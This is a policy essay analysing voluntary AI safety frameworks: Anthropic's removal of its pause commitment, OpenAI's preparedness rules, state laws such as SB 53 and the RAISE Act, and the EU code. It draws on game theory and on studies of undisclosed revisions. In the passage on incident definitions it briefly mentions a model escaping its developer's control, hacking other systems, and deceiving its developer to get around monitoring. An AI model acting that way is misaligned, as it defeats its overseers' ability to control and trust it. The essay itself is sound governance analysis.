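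OpenAI's provision for reducing its safeguards may still be better than having none. A company under heavy competitive pressure might otherwise weaken its policy quietly, and OpenAI has at least promised to announce any reduction and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In September 2026 OpenAI was also tightening its precautions. *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI had already announced that it was rewriting the whole framework, so the provision may change.

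Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework includes a commitment that could raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has significantly better protection against one of its priority risks, and could introduce an equivalent at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match or exceed that protection. For example, if OpenAI's monitoring were much better than Anthropic's and Anthropic could install something similar for the same 20% overhead, it would have to try. It would not necessarily have to delay a model in the meantime, so the commitment is weakest when a launch is close.

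The company did promise to delay in two other situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a similar argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

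Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors leaves out the case that caused most of the worry, a close race with at least one careless rival. The promise resembles the assurance game, but it requires evidence that every relevant rival is careful. If there are five such rivals, and each has an independent 80% chance of being careful and able to prove it, the chance that all five meet the condition is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

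Karnofsky acknowledges that Anthropic can learn little about its competitors' safeguards, and even less about models they use only internally. He sees these commitments mainly as a way to signal intentions, and thinks solving the coordination problem would require a different kind of mechanism.

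## Have voluntary frameworks served as drafts for law?

Law is the obvious candidate for such a mechanism because it can bind careless developers as well as careful ones. Supporters of voluntary frameworks have argued since 2023 that the frameworks serve as policy experiments, which make such laws easier to write and pass.

Suppose a legislator wants every developer to test its models for help with biological weapons. She doesn't know how long the tests take, what they cost or what a good one looks like, and the companies can tell her the idea is unworkable. If several of them already run such tests and describe them in public, she has evidence that the requirement is feasible and wording she can borrow. The companies also have less reason to fight the bill, since it would cost them little extra and impose the same cost on rivals that skip the tests.

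Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped refine the idea of responsible scaling policies, made this argument in a 2023 essay. He expected frameworks to inform regulators about existing practice, build support for serious precautions, and develop the procedures and experience that regulation would need. He also thought that published policies would give critics something specific to criticize, and that this criticism could show policymakers where the law had to be stricter.

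Christiano did not think frameworks could replace regulation. He doubted that every developer would adopt one or that anyone would supervise them adequately, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He guessed that a very good framework could cut the risk by a factor of ten, but he accepted that people could reasonably object to private companies imposing even a 1% risk of extinction. He thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He supported frameworks but would have had significant reservations if he had believed they made regulation harder to pass.

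Karnofsky similarly hoped that legislators could treat the companies' practices as a minimum and build on them if the political will to reduce AI risk was strong. If it was weak, he thought those practices might be the best anyone could get.

### What legislators took over

In the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice", but added that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public. New York's legislators used almost the same words in the final text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois' SB 315 as substantially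 modelled on the California and New York laws.

Three advocacy groups, rather than developers, sponsored the Californian bill. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists them as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The idea of a published framework had therefore won support beyond METR, which had proposed it, and the companies that had adopted it.

In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act places general duties on the providers of the most powerful models, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out steps for meeting them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

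| Law | Who must have a framework | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same group, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
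| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Adopt a framework; publish reports on new models; report incidents; undergo an annual independent audit | $3 million per violation, possibly less for a first one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Write and follow a framework; send it and its updates to the EU's AI Office; proceed only if risks are acceptable | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

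The $3 million figure for Illinois comes from Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, published before the governor signed the bill. Latham & Watkins mentions a separate limit for repeat violations, so the $3 million may apply only to those. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

The European fines can be much larger. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum is $300 million, while California's is $1 million per violation, though a company that broke several of California's rules could face several penalties.

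SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, internal governance and updates. These six were already common in voluntary frameworks. Anthropic also had an anonymous channel for staff complaints before California required one. Williams and Freund note that it had promised a yearly outside review of whether it was following its main procedures, which was before Illinois required annual audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies those audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and the laws in California and New York.

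Legislators also added duties of their own. Large developers in California must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework, although a reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt. These duties give the public and the state more information, but developers still set their own safety standards.

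### What they left out

California law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require any particular safeguard, such as a classifier or a given level of protection for the weights. A developer could also comply with the law under a framework that never requires it to hold back a model, whatever the review finds.

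In February 2026, Karnofsky argued more broadly that a requirement to have a framework had become a substantial part of the most promising AI legislation, but that nobody had come close to passing a law that required specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, policymakers cared enormously about whether a precaution would slow the industry down, so he thought they would find it much easier to require what developers already did than what no developer had tried.

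New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), prohibited the deployment of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning harm on the scale of a hundred deaths or serious injuries. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) shows that the ban was still in the version that became law in December 2025. The legislature replaced that version before it took effect, and the final Act contains no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

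The final Act forbids large developers from operating in New York without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers details such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, so a company that reported these accurately would meet the requirement even if its model were dangerous.

California's legislature had also passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required a "kill switch" for some systems and third-party audits. Stricter rules had thus won majorities in two state legislatures before governors vetoed them or lawmakers removed them. Karnofsky is right about the laws that were enacted, but stronger ones had more support than he implies.

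The European code is a more direct counterexample. Its signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. On paper, this is a duty to pause development as well as release. One reader of Karnofsky's essay asked how that commitment differed from the regulation he said did not exist.

The code lets signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company with lax criteria could accept a risk that a stricter company would not. The AI Act adds some outside pressure, since the European Commission can ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine those that refuse. That makes the code considerably stronger than SB 53, but still weaker than a rule specifying which safeguards a dangerous model needs.

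The California law and the European duties both applied in February 2026, but neither prevented Anthropic from removing the pause commitment from its RSP. For a duty to pause to survive such a change, the law itself would have had to specify when a company must pause.

The policy-experiment argument may help explain why the commitment to pause did not become law. Anthropic's classifiers gave policymakers a working example with known drawbacks. Policymakers had no comparable example of a pause, because no developer was publicly known to have halted a model because of such a commitment. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 provide some of the missing evidence about how stopping affects a company. Legislators who want to require pauses now have a better precedent than those who wrote the first state laws.

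### The cost of starting from a company's draft

A critic who replied to Christiano in 2023 objected that the companies had invented their own form of risk management and ignored existing, more comprehensive methods. He argued that governments would create a false sense of safety if they enforced the companies' version. The state laws are open to this objection because every developer defines its own thresholds. Two companies could release equally dangerous models with very different safeguards and both comply.

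When one state's law has a gap, other states can copy it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a de facto national standard. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators who follow that blueprint save time, but they may not reconsider choices that California made to get its bill signed.

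Lawmakers can also fix the text they copy. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and it applies the same condition to theft of model weights. *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill from the office of Rep. Trahan, uses very similar definitions but drops that condition from both. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it under the bill's definition. In California, the developer would have to report it only if it fell into another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

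A legal duty to follow a framework could also lead companies to promise less. Anthropic finished evaluations three days late under its first RSP, which was only a small embarrassment, but missing a deadline in a framework covered by SB 53 could bring a penalty. A cautious lawyer would tell the company to promise "regular" evaluations rather than set deadlines. New York's law makes such vagueness slightly harder, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires only a description of their approach.

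Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced individual commitments through successive versions of the frameworks. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the European code both require a review at least once a year, so the legal minimum seems to have become Microsoft's target.

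xAI's framework changed in a similar way. Until June 2026, its test for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie. The company replaced this with a general statement that it decides whether each systemic risk is acceptable, with a margin of security, which closely resembles the language of the European code. The old limit was remarkably lax, but at least an outsider could have checked it.

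Zhu's totals do not show that the law made such weakening more common. In revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72% afterwards. The comparison covers only twelve revisions, and language models did much of the classification under Zhu's supervision. Companies could also anticipate the law before it took effect in January 2026, so they may have made some of the earlier changes in response to it. The figures are stronger evidence that companies often loosen their frameworks than that legal duties cause them to do so.

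### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic's documents allow a closer test, because the company keeps its compliance document separate from the RSP. It published the compliance document, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. If legal liability makes companies more timid, the compliance document should be narrower or vaguer than the RSP.

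It is broader than the RSP in at least one respect, because it includes tiers for harmful manipulation, which the European code covers and the RSP's thresholds do not. Williams and Freund found that when Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, it dropped radiological and nuclear risks and removed references to cyber operations. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk still includes nuclear and radiological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks, so editing the RSP does not remove Anthropic's legal duties on those risks.

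The binding text is weaker on security audits, because its more general wording would be much harder for Anthropic to break. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic expected independent checks of its threat modelling, audits of whether its controls worked in practice, and periodic tests by renowned security experts. Zhu traced these commitments to the compliance framework, where Anthropic says that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed.

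The legal duty did not keep the thresholds fixed either. Anthropic revised the compliance framework's risk tiers on 2 March 2026, six days after it rewrote the RSP. It changed the threshold for automated research in June and again in July, the second time to match a new version of the RSP. SB 53 allows such changes as long as the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within thirty days. Anthropic also publishes a list of changes, which SB 53 does not require. But Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site hosting the framework, so readers could not check the list against the old wording.

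Keeping two documents may allow Anthropic to set more ambitious goals in the RSP, where missing one is less likely to bring a penalty, but it also puts the company's most ambitious promises in the document it regards as voluntary. California's attorney general might argue that SB 53 also covers the RSP, which fits the law's definition of a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Even if a court agreed, Anthropic could still change the RSP by publishing the new text and its reasons.

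## Are promises that nobody enforces worth anything?

Anthropic can change its RSP by publishing a new text, and no outsider can stop it. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. People can still reasonably believe cheap talk when the speaker wants roughly what they want.

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled an expert who knows something and a listener who has to act on it. Suppose an AI company knows how risky its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, where every score is equally likely. The public can't see the score and wants precautions that match it, while the company wants precautions that match a score 10 points lower. The public couldn't trust an exact score, because a company whose model scored 80 would announce 70.

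The company can still credibly say "low" or "high" if everyone understands that the line is at 70. The public responds to "low" with precautions of 35 and to "high" with 85, the average scores below and above the line. A company with a score of exactly 70 wants precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it doesn't care which word it uses. It does better by saying "low" if its score is below 70 and "high" if its score is above 70, so it tells the truth. If the company wanted precautions 25 points or more below the public's choice, the public could learn nothing from what it said.

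Frameworks also contain promises about what a company will do. In a 1996 survey of the theory, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin described two tests for a promise. The first is whether the speaker would want to keep it once others believed it. The second is whether the speaker would want others to believe it only if it was true. In an assurance game, a promise to be careful passes the first test but fails the second, because even a company that secretly plans to rush wants its rival to believe the promise and be careful. A promise to pause at great expense while rivals continue fails both tests.

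A costly signal, such as holding back a finished model, is more convincing because a careless company would find it too expensive to fake. A binding commitment goes further by changing what happens if the company breaks its word. For instance, a developer could deposit $500 million with a trustee and lose the money if it released a model without the promised safeguards.

### When a company would keep its word

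Suppose a company has promised not to release a model until safeguards are ready, and the safeguards are late. It can wait, release the model anyway and hope nobody finds out, or revise the promise and then release the model. Let D be the cost of the delay, R the cost of getting caught breaking the promise, p the probability of getting caught, and r the cost of revising the promise. A company that cares only about these costs waits if D is smaller than both pR and r. The invented figures below are in millions of dollars, with R set at 400.

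| Situation | Delay (D) | Secret breach (pR) | Revision (r) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 100 | 0.2 × 400 = 80 | 150 | Break the promise |
| Regular audits | 100 | 0.6 × 400 = 240 | 150 | Wait |
| Regular audits, easy revision | 100 | 0.6 × 400 = 240 | 30 | Revise the promise |
| Regular audits, easy revision, short delay | 20 | 0.6 × 400 = 240 | 30 | Wait |

Audits work by raising the chance of getting caught. With a D of 100 and an R of 400, the company stops gaining from a secret breach once that chance exceeds 25%. But if the company can revise the promise for 30, even a perfect auditor can't make it wait, because the auditor would only confirm that the company had followed the new text.

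A notice period would make revision less attractive. Suppose the safeguards need four more months, each month of delay costs 25, and a revision takes effect three months after publication. Revising the promise would then cost 105 (30 plus 75 for the three months of waiting), while waiting the full four months for the safeguards would cost 100. Anthropic's RSP has no notice period. Version 3.0 requires the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect.

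The example leaves out whether keeping the promise is a good idea. A company may discover that a safeguard is useless, or that pausing would give the lead to someone worse. In either case, a low r is an advantage. Holden Karnofsky's defence of the 2026 rewrite depends heavily on this possibility.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

In its first RSP, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not contain that promise.

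| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | No training or deployment of catastrophically dangerous models | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from state attackers | Required at the highest AI research threshold | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Showing that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Required once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A "strong argument" recommended for the whole industry |
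| Future safeguards | Left to later, stricter safety levels | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Overall level of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The existing safeguards stayed in place. Williams and Freund point out that the main change was to the starting point for future ones. Anthropic used to promise a high standard, with an escape clause that let it lower the standard if competitors did not match it. It now promises a lower standard, which it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

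Anthropic gave three reasons that, in its view, together made the old policy unworkable. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic could also hardly meet the requirements for the most capable models on its own. The company says it could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It chose to change the policy before its models became capable enough for the requirements to apply.

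The new Risk Reports partly replace the promise with an explanation. Anthropic must say whether a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If Anthropic relies on a comparison with competitors in a high-risk situation, it must also describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

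Under the old text, releasing a dangerous model without the required safeguards would have been a breach unless Anthropic used the escape clause. Under the new text, the company could release the model, publish a report admitting that the risk is high and explaining why it is proceeding, and break no promise. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the public scrutiny that a breach would have, or alert people to the danger as a pause would.

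The Roadmap is somewhat harder to abandon quietly. Anthropic calls the Roadmap's goals "not hard commitments", but says it will try not to lower them merely because it can't reach them. It also promises to keep old versions online and to discuss missed goals in its Risk Reports. Readers can therefore see when a goal has changed, though the change doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything.

### Was it ever a commitment?

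Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a commitment, but they also argued that a policy its author can revise at will was never a commitment. These accusations are hard to reconcile. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, combines them by looking at what Anthropic's employees told people. He says they told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He accepts that the text always allowed revisions, but complains that Anthropic's supporters dismissed people who warned that the company would revise the policy when a pause became expensive.

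His best evidence is a public exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher. A critic had complained that the RSP was unclear about when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment and suggested that the critic had not read the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He adds that Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on that question, and by April 2026 the probability was about 0%.

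After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they could not move. His earlier words support that distinction. But the critic wanted to know when Anthropic would actually pause, and a clear line does not settle that if the company can move it. Hubinger also said he had always expected RSPs to reduce risk mainly by becoming regulation, and that people should now put less weight on that hope.

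In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that it was easy to think Anthropic had committed to pausing even if other developers did not, and that the company is responsible for this impression. He denies that such a pause was ever a central goal of the 2023 project. He complains that many people see any loosening of the policy as dishonourable, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had shared that view.

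He also argues that rigid promises can do harm, because a company that guesses wrong about the future may have to assign its best people to a safeguard that no longer matters. He wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" while leaving room to change bad ones. This is a sensible aim, but someone outside the company would need to judge the reasons, because the public usually can't tell which kind of change a company is making and the company has a financial interest in how the change is judged. Anthropic's board approves each revision, which is a weaker check than an independent reviewer with the power to refuse.

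Another employee, Drake Thomas, said that the first RSP and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, on his own part as well, but still thinks version 3.0 is the better policy. Thomas recalled that staff had been discussing something like it since January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it. That gap matters to people who joined Anthropic in the meantime partly because of the old promise, and Thomas accepts that the RSP played some role in recruiting people worried about safety.

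Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to the rewrite at first and became more positive on closer reading. They see three choices that Anthropic could have made:

- It could have kept the promise and paused, which in its own view would have cost it the ability to do safety research at the frontier.
- It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added.
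- It could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which they think was the best of the three.

They worried less than others about losing the pause commitment because they had already thought a pause unlikely. But they list several promises Anthropic could still have made without much sacrifice, including minimum spending on the Roadmap's safety goals and board approval before releasing especially capable models. A spending promise would have been easier to check than a promise to be ambitious, and Anthropic could have kept it whatever its competitors did.

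Mowshowitz also thinks announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. But he says Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He thinks the RSP now contains statements of intent, and that Anthropic's employees should say they are "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to them. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

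He and Habryka don't think Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. They think a company can be right to break a promise and still deserve to lose trust for it. That seems the most reasonable view of the episode. If critics excused every broken promise that had a good explanation, r would fall close to zero for any company that could offer one.

### What OpenAI's framework lets its leaders do

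A company need not revise its framework if the existing text already lets its leaders overrule the safety staff. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how far OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows this. It uses affordance theory, which describes what an object makes possible and how strongly it pushes people towards an action. For example, a "keep out" sign requests that people stay away, while a locked gate refuses them entry.

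They began with a catalogue in which MIT researchers had sorted AI risks into 24 categories, and checked which categories OpenAI prioritised. By their count, the framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three. In the remaining 18, which include privacy, fraud and discrimination, it merely allows OpenAI to run tests. They then looked at the powers of OpenAI's leadership, its internal Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversees safety.

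OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the advisory group and can reject its recommendations or decide without its participation. The board committee can review his decisions, and the board "may" reverse them. Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework does not require anyone to take any safety measure.

That conclusion is less informative than it looks, because a much stricter voluntary policy would presumably fail the same test. They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they stress that the framework is only a PDF file, which would also be true of the stricter policy. The count of 24 categories is also a little unfair, since OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harms and tests its models for problems such as bias and invented facts under other procedures.

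Two of their other claims are weaker still. They argue that OpenAI "encourages" releasing models with a medium level of dangerous capability, partly because it removed the word "medium" from the framework. But OpenAI explained that the category had played no practical role, and a company that sets no extra requirement for a product has not necessarily encouraged its release. They also say that the chief executive, Sam Altman, helps lead the board's safety committee, citing a May 2024 announcement, but OpenAI reorganised the committee without him that September.

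These objections do not undermine the finding that OpenAI's framework lets Altman overrule the Safety Advisory Group. If the group recommended a two-month delay and Altman refused, he would have followed the framework, so OpenAI would neither face consequences for breaking a promise nor have to revise one. Outsiders might never learn of the disagreement, so the decision would depend mostly on how the company's leadership and board weighed the risk.

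### How many changes do companies disclose?

A company loses little by weakening a promise if nobody notices. Suppose the public reaction would lead to a loss of 150, but there is only a 50% chance that people notice. The expected loss is then 75, so a company that would lose 100 from the delay needed to keep its promise would weaken it instead.

Zhu measured how much of this a reader could learn from the companies themselves. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with the changelogs, announcements and marked-up texts that came with them, and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what they had to disclose or what followed from the result.

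For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn about it. Companies had published an account for eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account revealed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general kind of commitment that had changed | 134 | 34% |
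| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The headline figure of 64% undisclosed changes is the sum of the last two groups. Under the stricter and more intuitive meaning of "undisclosed," the figure is 30%. The difference matters because a company that announces "less prescriptive safeguard requirements" has told readers where to look, even if it has not said what it removed.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies failed to fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, dropped the example "2x" from a threshold for speeding up AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

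The February 2026 rewrite of the RSP contained 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened existing commitments, four strengthened them and 26 were additions. Anthropic fully identified 28, partly identified 31 and left out 27. It explained at length why it was giving up unilateral commitments, but did not mention that it had stopped promising to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Cyber operations had been the only entry on that list. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

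The undisclosed share depends on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, 49% of the changes were undisclosed by the broad measure and 20% by the narrow one. No other person independently checked Zhu's coding. Two other language models that coded a sample agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether a company had fully or only partly announced them. Most of that disagreement does not affect the narrow figure.

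A company may leave a change out of a changelog without meaning to hide it, because the person writing the changelog may describe only the changes they care about. Anyone can also compare the old and new versions of a policy. The Midas Project, a non-profit, does this for AI companies' policies and logs edits they have not announced. But a company could remove most of the problem with almost no effort by publishing a marked-up text every time. Anthropic did so for its next revision, in April 2026, and the markup showed all five material changes. Its written summaries alone would have left two of them at least partly hidden.

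### What an unenforceable promise can do

Unlike the hidden changes, the removal of the pause commitment was public. Newspapers reported it as a retreat from Anthropic's central safety promise, and people who had defended the company said they felt misled. Anthropic accepted this criticism, which suggests that it expected keeping the promise to hurt it more. It also revised the policy before any model required a pause. The revision would probably have looked much worse in the week of a launch.

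Anthropic kept an earlier promise that was easier to keep. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, said in response to the rewrite that he could recall only one case of someone at an AI company honouring a promise to do something expensive for safety. The biological safeguards of May 2025 are at least a partial counterexample. They took a great deal of work and annoyed some customers, but Anthropic put them in place when its policy called for them. It turned the requirement to protect its model weights against states into a recommendation. Meeting that requirement would have delayed its development, perhaps by years.

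We would expect this pattern from the example. A promise backed only by reputation can make a company keep a safeguard that it would otherwise have found somewhat too burdensome, as long as the embarrassment of abandoning it would be worse. Many useful precautions meet this condition, but those for the most dangerous models probably don't, since they are likely to require long delays.

Promises can also help people coordinate even when nobody enforces them, as the classifier requirement did across Anthropic's departments. But this only works if staff expect the rule to last, which is harder after the company has removed its best-known rule.

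The defence based on information is strongest where someone can check what a company reports. Farrell and Rabin counted a message as cheap talk only if the listener could not verify it. A Risk Report is therefore better evidence than the company's word if an independent expert has compared it with the underlying tests. Without that check, readers are like the public in Crawford and Sobel's model. They can learn something from a company that admits a high risk, because the admission goes against its interest, but they should learn much less from one that reports a low risk.

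Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad. Mowshowitz replies that public anger at broken commitments was the only thing enforcing them. Both are describing the backlash a company faces when it changes a commitment. If Karnofsky persuades people to stop objecting to revisions as such, Anthropic will find it easier to correct its mistakes, but its next promise will be worth less because breaking it will draw less anger.

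## Do voluntary frameworks hold off binding law?

A promise that nobody can enforce may still persuade people that a law is unnecessary. Voluntary action forestalls binding law when it lowers the demand for it. Economists often call this "preemption", which American lawyers use to mean federal law displacing state law. If frameworks forestall laws, a framework could improve one company's conduct and still leave the public worse off by preventing a stricter rule for every company.

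### Doing just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled forestalling as a way of keeping consumers out of politics. People who want a law have to find allies, hire experts and lobby legislators, which takes time and money. An industry can avoid the law by voluntarily offering enough protection that the extra protection a law would bring is no longer worth campaigning for.

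Suppose a law would require ten units of protection. Each unit is worth $10 million to the public and costs the industry $5 million. A campaign for the law costs the public $40 million and is certain to succeed. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with $60 million ($100 million in protection minus the $40 million campaign), while the companies pay $50 million. If the companies voluntarily provide six units, the public already has $60 million. A campaign would gain it another $40 million but cost the same amount, so the public has no reason to start one. The companies then pay $30 million instead of $50 million.

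Campaigns often fail, which makes forestalling cheaper. The next table assumes that the voluntary measures stay in place if the campaign fails. Its last two columns show the public's average result in millions of dollars.

| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Units needed to prevent it | Public's result if companies do nothing | Public's result with those units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 60 | 60 |
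| 80% | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| 50% | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 40% or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The public is never worse off here than if the companies had done nothing, and the companies save money. An economist can therefore count preventing a law as a gain, because nobody spends $40 million on a political fight.

That conclusion depends on several assumptions. One is that the public knows how much protection it is getting. If the companies claim six units and provide three, the public gives up a campaign worth $60 million for protection worth $30 million. Another is that the protection lasts. Suppose the companies cut it from six units to three after the campaigners have disbanded, when the chance of passing a law has fallen to 50%. A new campaign would gain $35 million on average and cost $40 million, so the public would be left with three units.

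The argument also assumes that the campaigners represent everyone at risk. Suppose each unit is worth another $10 million to people who have no part in the decision, such as foreigners or future generations. After subtracting the costs of the campaign and the protection, the total benefit to everyone is $110 million with the law and only $90 million with six voluntary units, yet the campaigners still have no reason to push for the law. The assumption seems especially doubtful for AI, because a catastrophe could harm people far beyond the country that writes the law.

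Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the theory in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their toxic releases when that threat increased. But conservationists can also sue a factory or embarrass its owners, so the firms may have been responding to more than the threat of a law. The result also shows only that pressure leads to voluntary action, not that the action prevents a law.

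Voluntary action can delay a law even if it doesn't prevent it. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model of companies, activists and regulators, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A two-year delay to a rule about factory smoke means two more years of smoke, but in AI, two years could bring several generations of more capable models, so the harm from delay could outweigh the savings.

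### Do people stop asking for a law?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials that tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes weaken demand for law. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

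In an article for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), Malhotra said that a company may go beyond what the law requires to signal that it is solving the problem and that onerous regulation would be a waste.

The results for activists and officials are more worrying than those for voters. Most voters have probably never read an AI company's safety framework, so it can hardly change their minds. Activists and officials are more likely to know about it, and a campaign for a law depends on them. If a modest pledge satisfies them, the campaign may never start.

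Still, these experiments measure how people respond to information that researchers give them. In a real dispute, opponents can spend months explaining what is wrong with a company's promises, and an accident can suddenly make those promises look inadequate. The experiments are good evidence that voluntary promises can forestall binding law, but they can't show how often this happens in AI.

### From the 2023 commitments to the state laws

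The White House commitments of July 2023 are a poor example of voluntary commitments holding off binding rules. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the Biden administration said it was already developing an executive order. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and it required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the results of their safety tests.

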